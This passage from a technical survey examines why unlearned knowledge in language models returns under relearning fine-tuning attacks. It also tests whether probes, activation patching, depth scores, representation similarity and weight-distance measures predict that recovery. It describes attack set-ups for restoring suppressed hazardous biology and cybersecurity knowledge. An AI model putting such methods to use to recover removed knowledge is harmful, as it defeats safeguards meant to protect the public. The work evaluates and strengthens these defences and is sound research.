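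The researchers explain CIR through the weights instead. They estimate that relearning reverses a weight update at a rate proportional to α × β, where α and β measure how strongly the two directions combined in the update are present in the attacker's activations and gradients. If the directions left after CIR's filtering have a tenth of the leading α and a tenth of the leading β, relearning reverses the update a hundred times more slowly. This explanation is plausible, but it was developed for a method already known to work.

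The theorems also don't explain the effect of the mean activation, because they concern only variation around it. With the variant of MCU that left the mean in the loss, the model recovered much more biology knowledge than with MCU, but about the same amount of cybersecurity knowledge.

### Weights that the attack data do not use

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) base their explanation on the gradients of individual weights. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input channel. If a channel is inactive on the attack data, fine-tuning does not change its weights, so any unlearning edits to them survive. Unlearning should therefore resist fine-tuning on retain data if it edited weights that matter mainly for the forget set. This protection should weaken if the attacker trains on forget data, which activates the channels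 feeding those weights.

Their method, forget–retain pruning (FRP), sets such weights to zero. They tested it on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives Extraction Strength on the forgotten answers, averaged over the three forget splits. The FRP row is for a version with a moderate penalty for removing weights that matter for retained data.

| Model | Utility before attack | Before attack | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
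|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| FRP | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

NPO and FRP have similar clean scores, but NPO regained about twice as much knowledge as FRP when the attacker used both forget and retain data. FRP's protection weakened under that attack, as the theory predicts. However, NPO and RMU also regained the most knowledge under it, so this result doesn't favour the theory over others. In the FRP model, forget data alone restored hardly more knowledge than retain data, although the theory predicts that forget data should be much more effective.

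### The pull of pretraining

An older theory attributes the quick return to the amount of training data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats a model as a compressor of its training data, and argues that further training disturbs what the model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Models see far more data in pretraining than in later alignment training, so further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour, which the paper calls elasticity. The paper did not study unlearning, but the theory may apply because unlearning is also a small amount of training after a very large amount.

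*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes rebound, another prediction of this theory, in which more deeply aligned models revert faster. If rebound applied to unlearning, the knowledge would return sooner after a longer unlearning run.

### Two timescales of forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found the opposite in an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. Each sequence begins as one symbol, and rules replace every symbol with two symbols at each of four levels, producing 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules. They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six rules. They did not penalise the three deleted rules, so this was ordinary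 fine-tuning on narrower data rather than an unlearning method.

Deleted rules quickly fell from half of the rules the model used to almost none, disappearing first at the lowest level of the grammar. The model's representations changed much later. When Luo and colleagues replaced a kept rule in the input with a deleted rule for the same symbol, the activations stayed almost identical until they had fine-tuned the model for orders of magnitude more steps. A linear probe trained only on kept rules could still identify symbols written with deleted ones. The model also still used deleted rules in its input to predict what came next, but seeing them did not lead it to write them, so a prompting test would have missed the surviving knowledge.

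The changes in behaviour and in representations depend differently on the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly η at every step. Covering a distance D takes about D/η steps if they all point the same way, and about (D/η)² if their directions are random. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore triple the number of steps in the first case and multiply it by nine in the second. Results at three learning rates matched the first pattern for behaviour and the second for representations, which suggests that accumulated noise, rather than steps in a consistent direction, erases the representations.

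A second experiment supported this explanation. Luo and colleagues altered the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay without restoring the deleted behaviour.

When checkpoints were trained on the full grammar again, later checkpoints took more steps to relearn the deleted rules, contrary to the rebound prediction. The increase began while probe accuracy was still almost perfect, because fine-tuning was still making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to undo that too. Before the representations decayed, the model relearned rules above the lowest level faster than a new network learned them. By the end, it kept that advantage only for the top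 level. This test used a single training run.

Luo and colleagues found a similar result when they took a 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French and fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French before step 100. It could relearn French almost immediately from the step-100 checkpoint, but from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, relearning took almost as long as it did for a model trained only on English. Pretraining had lasted 100,000 steps, so the gap between quick recovery and near-erasure was less than 1% of the length of pretraining. In larger coding models trained to drop certain formatting styles, the separate timescales for suppression and erasure appeared only in some cases.

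If unlearning works the same way, stopping as soon as the clean forget score reaches chance leaves the representations intact. A low learning rate, which developers may choose to protect utility, would widen the gap between the drop in score and the change in representations. Running for longer is not an obvious remedy, because random drift isn't aimed at the forget set and would probably also erode any other knowledge that the retain data don't keep refreshing.

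Luo and colleagues' work is also relevant to the MCU theorems, which rely on linear training. A linearised version of their transformer lost the lowest-level rules at the same pace as the original but lost the higher-level rules more slowly. Linear theory may therefore describe the start of unlearning better than the later stages.

### What would refute each theory

The MCU theorems suggest a way to forecast a model's recovery without attacking that model. The forecast is the sum of each direction's change ratio multiplied by its expected recovery, 1 − exp(−c × s × T). With the figures used above, a model with 90% of its change in the dominant direction and 10% in the minor one would recover about 90% of the change in ten steps. With the shares reversed, it would recover about 14%. These percentages refer to changes in activations, and the forecast does not give the resulting change in accuracy.

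| Theory | What should forecast recovery | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant directions | The share of unlearning's change that lies in high-variance directions | Models with equal clean scores recover equally, whatever that share is |
| Unused weights | How far the attack data activate the weights that unlearning edited | Retain data reverse edits on channels they do not activate |
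| Elasticity | The amount of unlearning, with more leading to a faster return | Longer unlearning slows the return, as it did in Luo and colleagues' grammar |
| Two timescales | Whether unlearning ran long enough, at its learning rate, for representations to decay | Early and late checkpoints with equal clean scores relearn at the same speed |

Sondej and Yang's longer CIR runs partly test these theories. In those runs, ten times the damage barely lowered accuracy after the attack. Elasticity predicts a faster return, which Sondej and Yang did not see. The dominant-direction theory fits better, because its recovery ratio doesn't depend on how far unlearning moved the activations. The two-timescale account could also be right if even the longer runs ended before the representations began to decay. Checking the representations at several points in such a run, and attacking each checkpoint,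 would help decide between these last two explanations.

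## Linear probes on hidden activations as predictors

A linear probe is a simple way to check whether a model's activations still carry knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. It takes little compute because it trains only a small classifier and leaves the model's weights fixed. If probe accuracy predicted how much knowledge an attack recovers, developers could compare unlearned models without attacking every one.

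### Fitting a probe

To probe an unlearned model, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect questions that the original model could answer, and split them into a training part and a test part that share no facts.
2. Run each question through the unlearned model with a candidate answer attached, and record the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Fit a classifier on the training part that predicts from h whether the attached answer is correct.
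4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the test part.
5. Repeat the process at other layers.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that an answer is correct as:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average prediction error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², which discourages large weights.

The penalty matters because activations have many dimensions. Llama-2-7B's have 4,096, so a classifier fitted on 1,000 examples can usually match any labels perfectly, even random ones. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) therefore combined the penalty with early stopping, using a separate validation set to decide when to end training. They probed the fifth layer from the end after finding similar accuracy at most layers except the very early and very late ones.

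Reporting the highest test accuracy among many layers would inflate the result. With 200 two-option test questions, the accuracy of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of 3.5 points around 50%. The best of 32 independent layers would score about 57% by luck. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing the layer on validation questions is still safer.

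### Why one probe accuracy means little on its own

Suppose a probe on an unlearned model gets 70% of two-option questions right. If the same kind of probe gets 75% on the original model and 50% on a never-exposed one, most of the readable knowledge is still there. If those two figures are 95% and 68%, nearly all of it has gone. With P for probe accuracy on the unlearned (u), never-exposed (n) and original (o) models, the comparison can be written as:

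residual share = (Pᵤ − Pₙ) / (Pₒ − Pₙ)

The share is 20/25 (80%) in the first case and 2/27 (7%) in the second. Replacing the never-exposed model's score with the 50% expected from guessing would raise the second share to 20/45 (44%).

A probe can do well on a never-exposed model because it learns from its own labelled examples. On WMDP's biology questions, for instance, the longest option is correct more often than chance. If the activations encode answer length, a probe could learn that pattern from its training questions without relying on hidden biology knowledge.

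Chance level is still useful for checking the original model. If a probe scores close to chance on that model, it can't detect the knowledge at that layer, so a low score on the unlearned model is uninformative.

A never-exposed model is needed to judge how much knowledge one model retains, but not to rank several models that come from the same original. Pₒ and Pₙ are the same for all of them, so raw probe accuracy gives the same order as the residual share.

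### Probes on language models in 2024

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, probed a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich's clean score, "Familiarity", is GPT-4's grade of how well a model continues text about Harry Potter. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

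Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to create two-option trivia questions, then trained linear probes to identify the correct answer from the activations. On the easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. They also tried contrastive probes, which look for a direction that separates the two possible answers to each question and use no labels from which they could learn the answers. These did similarly well on both models.

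The probes showed that Familiarity was misleading, but so did an ordinary trivia test. The unlearned model answered the two-option questions nearly as well as the original and did better on short-answer questions. This experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe can find knowledge that a well-chosen clean test would miss.

Lynch and colleagues also attacked the same model by fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences (about 10% of the series' text) from the first three Harry Potter books. This brought its Familiarity close to the original model's. The result is consistent with the high probe accuracy, but one unlearned model isn't enough to tell whether probes rank models by how much knowledge they recover. Hu and colleagues' objection to attack text that contains answers also applies here.

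Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader study. They turned 21 existing tasks into two-option questions, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each task, and then trained it on random labels to make it forget the task. The forgetting often did not carry over to new questions. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model still got 86% right after training on 1,000 randomly labelled examples. On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell much closer to 50%.

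Probe accuracy hardly changed in either kind of task. The probes still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones after the model's own answers had become almost random, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was shallow.

However, these tasks mostly test skills, which a probe can learn from examples. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled sentence pairs may judge new pairs using general features of language that the random labels did not disturb. No version of Llama-2-7B without these skills was available for comparison, so some of the probe's accuracy may be unrelated to the forgotten ability.

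Zhang and colleagues also retrained their models on the correct labels after the forgetting, which amounts to a relearning attack. They used this to compare the order of learning with the order of forgetting, and found that the examples a model learned first tended to be the ones it forgot last. They did not compare relearning with probe accuracy, so the study shows that information survived, but not whether models recovered faster when more of it survived.

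According to a summary by Lee, Kim and Jo, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) traced which parts of a network recall a fact, then used trained probes to confirm that knowledge remained after unlearning. They object that such studies are mainly diagnostic. Each needs its own extra training, and neither this work nor Lynch and colleagues' provides a standard score for comparing methods.

### Reading TOFU answers from a middle layer

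Dorna and colleagues tried to include a probe in their tests of metrics on TOFU. Their probe was an output layer, which turns activations into words, rather than a classifier that judges answers. They trained it for ten passes on the 90% of TOFU that the models were supposed to keep, then attached it to layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. The training data did not include the forgotten answers, so the probe could not have learned them from it.

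They then recalculated each metric from the decoded answers and divided the never-exposed model's score by the unlearned model's, capping the ratio at 1. A ratio well below 1 would mean that the unlearned model's middle layer revealed more than the never-exposed model's. The researchers say the ratio reached 1 for every metric, but their table shows 1.0 for seven of the twelve, 0.99 for four, and 0.83 for one that measures whether a model was trained on a text. The test barely distinguished the metrics, so they dropped it.

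These values may not show that unlearning removed the knowledge from layer 11. Dorna and colleagues also report that the decoded answers scored poorly on all metrics, and two equally poor scores give a ratio of 1. If the output layer could decode almost nothing from any model, the test would give the same result whether or not the knowledge was there. Applying the same output layer to the original model, which knows the answers, would settle this.

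Wang and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed here. They tested 24 combinations of model, method and forget set with both middle-layer decoding and relearning, but they correlated the two sets of scores with the clean scores rather than with each other. Correlating the decoded scores with the relearned scores would show whether knowledge decoded from the middle layers predicts what fine-tuning recovers.

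### Image classifiers that score zero on the forgotten class

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, report both probe results and attack results for several unlearned image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and then made it forget one, airplanes. They could also train never-exposed models from scratch on the other nine categories, because image networks take little compute to train.

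For the probe, they froze each network, attached a new linear layer to its last activations and trained that layer on all ten categories. In the relearning attack, they fine-tuned the whole network on five images of the forgotten category and counted the passes until accuracy on new images of that category reached 90%. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten category (%) | Probe accuracy on forgotten category (%) | Attacks that recovered it | Passes needed | Accuracy on other categories at recovery (%) |
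|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
| Never-exposed | 0.0 | 45.1 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | – | – | – |

All five unlearned models in the table scored essentially zero on airplanes and between 96.9% and 99.0% on the other categories. Their clean scores differed little, but probe accuracy ranged from 46% to 83%.

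Random guessing is the wrong baseline. It would score 10% among ten categories, but the probe reached 45% on the never-exposed model, which had not trained on airplanes, evidently because features learned from other objects help to identify them. SCRUB would seem to have kept 41% of the original model's readable information if measured against guessing, but it kept 2% when measured against the never-exposed model. Against that same model, SSD and POUR-D each kept 47%, Amnesiac 56% and POUR-P 72%.

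Among the four attacked methods, higher probe accuracy went with slower recovery, the opposite of what we would expect if probe accuracy predicted recovery. Amnesiac had the highest probe accuracy and never recovered, while SCRUB had the lowest and recovered in five passes or fewer. SSD and POUR-D had the same probe accuracy, but POUR-D's successful runs took about half as long as SSD's. The rank correlation between higher probe accuracy and slower recovery is about 0.95, but four methods are too few for this to mean much. Yong and colleagues discuss the probes and the attack separately and do not make this comparison.

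SCRUB's quick recovery also reflected little recovered knowledge. By the time the model recognised 90% of airplanes, it misclassified every image from the other categories, so it was probably labelling almost everything an airplane. A language model can similarly gain accuracy on multiple-choice questions by switching to a different answer letter. It would be unfair to count SCRUB's gain as knowledge that the probe had missed.

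The Amnesiac result is harder to dismiss. The probe identified airplanes far better from this model's activations than from a never-exposed model's, but the attack failed all three times. One likely reason is that the probe trained on 5,000 labelled airplanes and the attack on only five. The information the probe found may be too scattered for an attack to use with so few examples. Repeating the attack on the same model with more examples would test this explanation.

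The results for SSD and POUR-D do favour probes, but in a more limited way. Both had much higher probe accuracy than the never-exposed model, and whenever they recovered, they did so sooner than any never-exposed model. They also kept far more of their accuracy on other categories. In these two cases, the probe correctly indicated a head start, but not how large it was.

Yong and colleagues report probe accuracy on the forget set, which was part of the probe's training data. The probe probably memorised little, because it had 50,000 training images and fairly few dimensions. But it trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate, so its accuracy may partly reflect how easily a classifier finds the information, and longer training might narrow the differences between models.

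### When a low probe score is misleading

A probe can score low on an unlearned model because unlearning damaged the model's activations in general. After UNSIR, another method that Yong and colleagues tested, probe accuracy on airplanes was 54%, fairly close to the never-exposed model's 45%. But on the other nine categories it was only 24%, compared with 98% for the never-exposed model. A probe therefore needs its own utility score, which is its accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep.

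SCRUB passed both checks, with 46% on airplanes and 98% on the other categories, but its activations differed from those of models that had never seen airplanes. For airplane images, its activations had an average similarity of 0.52 to those of the never-exposed models, where 1 is a perfect match, while the never-exposed models averaged 0.80 with one another. Unlearning also shifted SCRUB's average activation for other images in a different direction than retraining did. The cosine between the two shifts was −0.28, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.54 for a never-exposed model.

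Those differences show that a model can match a never-exposed model on a probe without resembling it internally, but they don't prove that SCRUB kept knowledge of airplanes. SCRUB's clean forgetting also got worse on larger datasets and models, so its good probe result may be specific to this small setting.

A probe can also miss knowledge because unlearning has moved it. In one example, Lee, Kim and Jo tested whether a TOFU model that had learned to reply "I don't know" still carried the answer "historical fiction" in its activations. They scored erasure from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). Reading the activations through the original model's output layer gave 0.80, with apparently complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13. Activation patching, which runs the activations through the original model's remaining layers, gave only 0.21.

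The output layer in that example was fixed, but a probe is trained on the unlearned model's own activations, so it can adapt to some changes in them. Suppose unlearning rotates every activation h to Rh. A new probe with weights Rw makes the same predictions as the original probe with weights w, because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. If the original probe is reused on the unlearned model, its weights no longer match the rotated activations, and a drop in its accuracy could be mistaken for erasure.

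Even a newly trained linear probe fails if the answer depends on a combination of features. For example, two features might each be +1 or −1, with "yes" the correct answer only when they match. No linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right, and if all four are equally common, logistic regression does no better than chance. The network's later layers could still compute the answer. So could a small neural network used as a probe, but a more powerful probe is also better at learning the task from its own training labels.

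### When a high probe score is misleading

Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs even though a linear classifier could tell their activations apart. Suppose W is the weight matrix of the output layer and z is a vector with Wz = 0. Adding z to the activation h of every forget-set image changes no output, because W(h + z) = Wh. But it shifts the score of a linear classifier with weights w by w · z, which can be nonzero.

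This construction suits image networks, which usually have more activation dimensions than categories. A language model's vocabulary is usually larger than its number of activation dimensions, so its output layer may not ignore any direction completely. The construction can still work in the middle of the network if later layers ignore part of an earlier layer's output.

In the proof, the shift is the same for every image in the forget set, so a classifier could use it only to tell which images someone had tried to remove. Identifying those images would matter for privacy, since it reveals what was in the training data, but it wouldn't help an attacker recover a fact. A probe can indicate recoverable knowledge only if it separates right answers from wrong ones within the forget set.

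Dividing the facts as Deeb and Roger do would help ensure this, because the probe then can't learn the test answers from its labels. This works for separate facts such as birthdays but not for skills such as translation, where any useful set of examples teaches part of the skill.

### Probe accuracy as a forecast

The main argument for probes is that their accuracy can vary among models whose clean forget scores are all at the floor, so it might predict which ones recover. This is plausible because if the answer is still present in the activations, fine-tuning only has to teach the later layers to use it, which should take less training than storing it again.

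But a probe doesn't measure how hard it is to reconnect the information to the output. In Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, relearning had already begun to slow while probe accuracy was almost perfect. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe detected the secret perfectly, but whether the secret came back depended on the attack data. Once a probe's accuracy is close to 100%, it also can't distinguish one vulnerable model from another.

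Someone with access to the weights can use a probe as an attack. The probe can choose the correct option on multiple-choice questions that the model now answers at random, so its accuracy counts as post-attack accuracy for that format. But a probe can't write explanations or instructions, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what an attacker could get the model to produce.

Che and colleagues' published checkpoints would be well suited to testing probes as predictors, since the attack results already exist. Someone could fit probes on part of WMDP's biology questions, choose the layer on a second part and measure accuracy on the rest. They could then check whether adding probe accuracy to the clean scores improves a forecast of post-attack accuracy. Collecting the activations takes only one pass through the model for each question and option, which requires far less compute than running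 eleven attacks.

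## Activation patching, weight distance and other internal measurements

Activation patching uses the original model to read the unlearned model's activations, so it needs no training, unlike a probe. A researcher runs the same text through both models and copies the unlearned model's activations into the original one. If the original model can still produce the answer from them, the information survived unlearning.

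### The Unlearning Depth Score step by step

The Unlearning Depth Score of Lee, Kim and Jo expresses the result of this test as a number from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). It uses the original model, the unlearned model and a model that was never exposed to the knowledge being removed. For each TOFU question, a language model splits the correct answer into an opening, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", and the fact itself, "Seoul, South Korea". Each of the three models receives the question and the full correct answer, so none has to generate text. A model uses the activation at each position to predict the next token, and the researchers replace only the activations that predict the fact.

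1. Run the original model and record the log-probability it gives to each token of the fact.
2. Copy the never-exposed model's activations at one layer into the original model, and record the average fall in log-probability. Repeat at every layer. Call the fall at layer l the baseline loss, B.
3. Drop the layers where B is 0.05 or less, because differences that small are mostly noise.
4. Repeat step 2 with the unlearned model's activations to get U, the unlearned loss, at each remaining layer.
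5. Divide U by B at each layer. Raise negative ratios to 0 and lower ratios above 1 to 1.
6. Average the ratios, weighting each layer by B:

score = Σ (B × ratio) / Σ B

The score for the whole model is the average over all the facts.

Suppose two layers pass step 3, with baseline losses of 2.0 and 1.0 and unlearned losses of 0.5 and 0.9. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.9, and the score is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.9) / 3.0, or about 0.47. The unweighted average would be 0.58. The first layer counts for more because it holds more of the knowledge. In that layer, patching in the never-exposed model's activations cuts the probability of each token to e⁻², or 14% of its original value, while patching in the unlearned model's activations cuts it to 61%.

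The limit in step 5 stops one ruined layer from masking knowledge that remains in another. If the unlearned losses were 0.5 and 5.0, the second ratio would count as 1 and the score would be 0.5. But if unlearning ruined the activations at every layer, the score would be 1 regardless of how much knowledge remained in the weights. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore recommend checking utility as well. Patching in activations for facts the model was supposed to keep would be a more direct check, because the loss there should be close to zero.

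### Checks and case studies

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score at three model sizes, using models trained without some or all of the facts in the forget set.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score follows the share of missing facts closely. The last row has to be 1 because that model supplies the baseline. None of these models went through unlearning, so the check doesn't show that the score detects suppressed knowledge in models larger than the one-billion-parameter models in the main experiment.

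In the first case study, the "historical fiction" example from the section on probes, the model had learned to reply "I don't know". Patching gave ratios of only 0 to 0.23 at the middle layers, where results from the original output layer suggested complete erasure. Both methods gave 0.25 at the last layer, because no later layers remain to process the activations.

The loss at that last layer was 0.436, so with the unlearned model's final activations the answer kept about 65% of its original probability per token, compared with 18% with the never-exposed model's. Measuring the answer's probability in the ordinary way would probably have shown this too. The model refuses at the start of a reply, and the test bypasses the refusal by supplying the opening of the correct answer.

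This may also explain the second case study, of a model trained with IDK-NLL. It scored 0.624 on 21 yes/no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that training on "I don't know" changes deeper layers for yes/no questions because it contradicts a yes or no, but doesn't contradict a name. However, the model has to predict "Yes" at the very start of its answer, which is where it learned to start refusing. A name comes later, after words such as "The author's full name is". The difference may therefore come from where the fact sits in the answer rather than from how deeply unlearning reached. Starting the yes/no answers with "The answer is" would test this.

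### Without a never-exposed model

Models that were never exposed to the target knowledge rarely exist when that knowledge comes from pretraining, so Lee, Kim and Jo offer a simpler version of the score that omits this baseline and averages the unlearned loss over all layers and facts. Its ranking of their 150 models had a correlation of 0.994 with the full score's ranking.

A developer could therefore compare several unlearned versions of one model, but a single result would be hard to interpret. An average loss of 0.4 could mean that unlearning almost completely erased facts that are easy to partly guess, or that it slightly suppressed facts the original model knew very well. The high correlation also comes from TOFU, where the facts are all of one kind and the models learned them in the same way. Hazardous knowledge from pretraining varies much more, and nobody has tested the simpler version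 on it.

The depth score's stability under relearning doesn't show that it predicts recovery. Rybak and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they attacked seven of the same methods with prompts, on the same TOFU split and a model of the same size. SimNPO and AltPO had the highest depth scores of the seven (0.739 and 0.816), yet the long prompt search recovered 60% and 30% of their answers. IDK-NLL had the lowest score, 0.251, and the search recovered 22% of its answers. The rank correlation between depth and recovery is about +0.5, whereas it would be negative if deeper unlearning predicted less recovery. This doesn't refute the score as a predictor, because the two groups trained their models separately, seven methods are too few, and relearning would be a fairer test than prompting.

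Choosing settings by the depth score changes which models a developer would pick. When Lee, Kim and Jo added the depth score to their selection formula, the preferred learning rate for NPO rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and the depth score rose by 0.199. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that low learning rates suppress behaviour long before they change the representations.

### Representation similarity

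Other measurements compare activations or weights directly, without asking whether the answer is in them. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used four of these to separate reversible from irreversible forgetting:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the directions in which the activations vary most before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift is how far the average activation moves within the plane of the original model's two leading principal components.
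- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same texts relative to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change it.
- Fisher information is the average squared gradient for each weight, which is large where a small change in the weight would alter the predictions.

Xu and colleagues trained Yi-6B to unlearn arXiv abstracts and code. After a single deletion request, accuracy on the forget set fell, but fine-tuning once on that set often restored it to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 throughout, and the Fisher values changed only slightly. These measurements indicate that little had changed inside the model, which is consistent with the knowledge coming back.

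They then sent 100 deletion requests one after another. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. Mean PCA distance is the size of the PCA shift on forget-set text before the attack, averaged over layers.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance | Forget accuracy after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
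| 0.00003 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 2.1 |

The distance for the highest learning rate is more than ten times the others, and its 95% confidence interval across four random seeds (60 to 206) doesn't overlap with theirs. Xu and colleagues conclude that mean PCA distance carries information about recovery that accuracy doesn't. The gradient ascent results don't clearly show this, because the clean forget score ranks the three models in the same order.

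The results for random-label training make the case better. At the two higher learning rates, forget accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0% and retain accuracy was 0.4% and 0.0%, so the clean scores were practically identical. After relearning, the first model reached 80.8% and the second 4.3%. Some difference inside the models must account for this. But the comparison of mean PCA distance with recovery across seeds covers only gradient ascent, so it doesn't show whether the distance would have predicted which of these two models recovered more.

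All these models were useless before the attack. The one with the large PCA distance also ended at 1.8% on the retain set, so relearning restored neither the knowledge it was meant to forget nor the knowledge it was meant to keep. The distance predicted which broken models could be repaired, but a developer usually needs to know whether a working model with a low forget score still contains knowledge it was meant to forget.

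The attack may also have contributed to the failures. After only six requests at the highest learning rate, relearning lowered one model's accuracy on the forget set from 77.0% to 61.6%, even though it trained the model on that set. A gentler attack might have recovered more from the models that Xu and colleagues call irreversible.

They did find one apparent case of lasting forgetting in a working model. It used WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights, and the PCA distances were large on the forget set but modest on the retain set. But the attacks on this model used only retained or unrelated data, which made them an easier test than the main experiments, where a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

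If the dominant-direction theory is right, mean PCA distance could also miss resistance to relearning. It covers only the two leading directions in each layer, so a model unlearned with MCU could resist relearning and still have a small distance.

The evidence for CKA and Fisher information is weaker, because both poorly separated the two pools of TOFU models in tests by Lee, Kim and Jo. CKA can change when unlearning rearranges the activations without removing any knowledge. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, CKA distinguished a collapsed model from a lightly edited one, but those were extreme cases.

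### Weight distance and where the change lies

The simplest measurement is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) links resistance to attack with this distance in experiments on image classifiers. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested the idea on language models and argue that which weights change matters more than how far they move.

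Their alternative, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), gives each weight two importance values. The first is the weight's size multiplied by the ratio of its input activation on forget-set text to that on retain-set text. The second uses the inverse ratio. With F and R for the two sets of values and D for the squared changes that unlearning made:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

For example, a model might have two weights of equal size, the first with inputs four times as active on forget-set text and the second with the reverse. F would then be (4, 0.25) and R would be (0.25, 4). If unlearning changed only the first weight, FRAG would be about 0.94. If it changed both weights equally, FRAG would be 0, although the total distance would be larger.

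The next table covers five methods on TOFU with Llama models of one and three billion parameters. FRAG values are in hundredths. The score after attack is Extraction Strength on the forgotten answers, measured after fine-tuning on both forget and retain data. Selective Pruning, like Chen and colleagues' own FRP, sets weights to zero.

| Method | Distance, 1B | FRAG, 1B | After attack, 1B | Distance, 3B | FRAG, 3B | After attack, 3B |
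|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.441 | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 1.51 | 0.002 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.742 | 1.49 | 0.007 | 0.755 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.237 | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.443 |
| FRP | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.201 | 162.3 | 3.738 | 0.195 |

Weight distance mainly separates pruning from ordinary training, because setting a weight to zero changes it by its full size, whereas training changes it only slightly. Among the three trained methods, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far at both sizes, but models unlearned with RMU recovered more than twice as much knowledge.

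For 30 individual checkpoints, Chen and colleagues report rank correlations with the recovery gap of −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG, where −1 would be a perfect forecast. Without FRP, which uses the same importance values as FRAG, the correlations are −0.10 and −0.74. FRAG predicted the recovery gap well in this study, which is one of the few to test an internal measurement directly against recovery in language models.

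The averages in the table are less favourable to FRAG. Its rank correlation with the score after attack is −0.6 for the smaller model and −0.3 for the larger, while distance gives −0.6 for both. Each average covers three forget splits, so FRAG's better result on individual checkpoints may come partly from differences between the splits rather than between the methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes pruning from training far more clearly than it ranks the methods that use training.

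They didn't compare FRAG with the clean scores, but their figures make the comparison possible. Over the same five methods, clean Extraction Strength has almost no rank correlation with the score after attack (+0.1 for the smaller model and −0.1 for the larger). Utility predicts that score about as well as the internal measurements do, with correlations of +0.7 and +0.6, and models with higher utility tended to recover more knowledge. Five methods are too few to establish any of these relationships.

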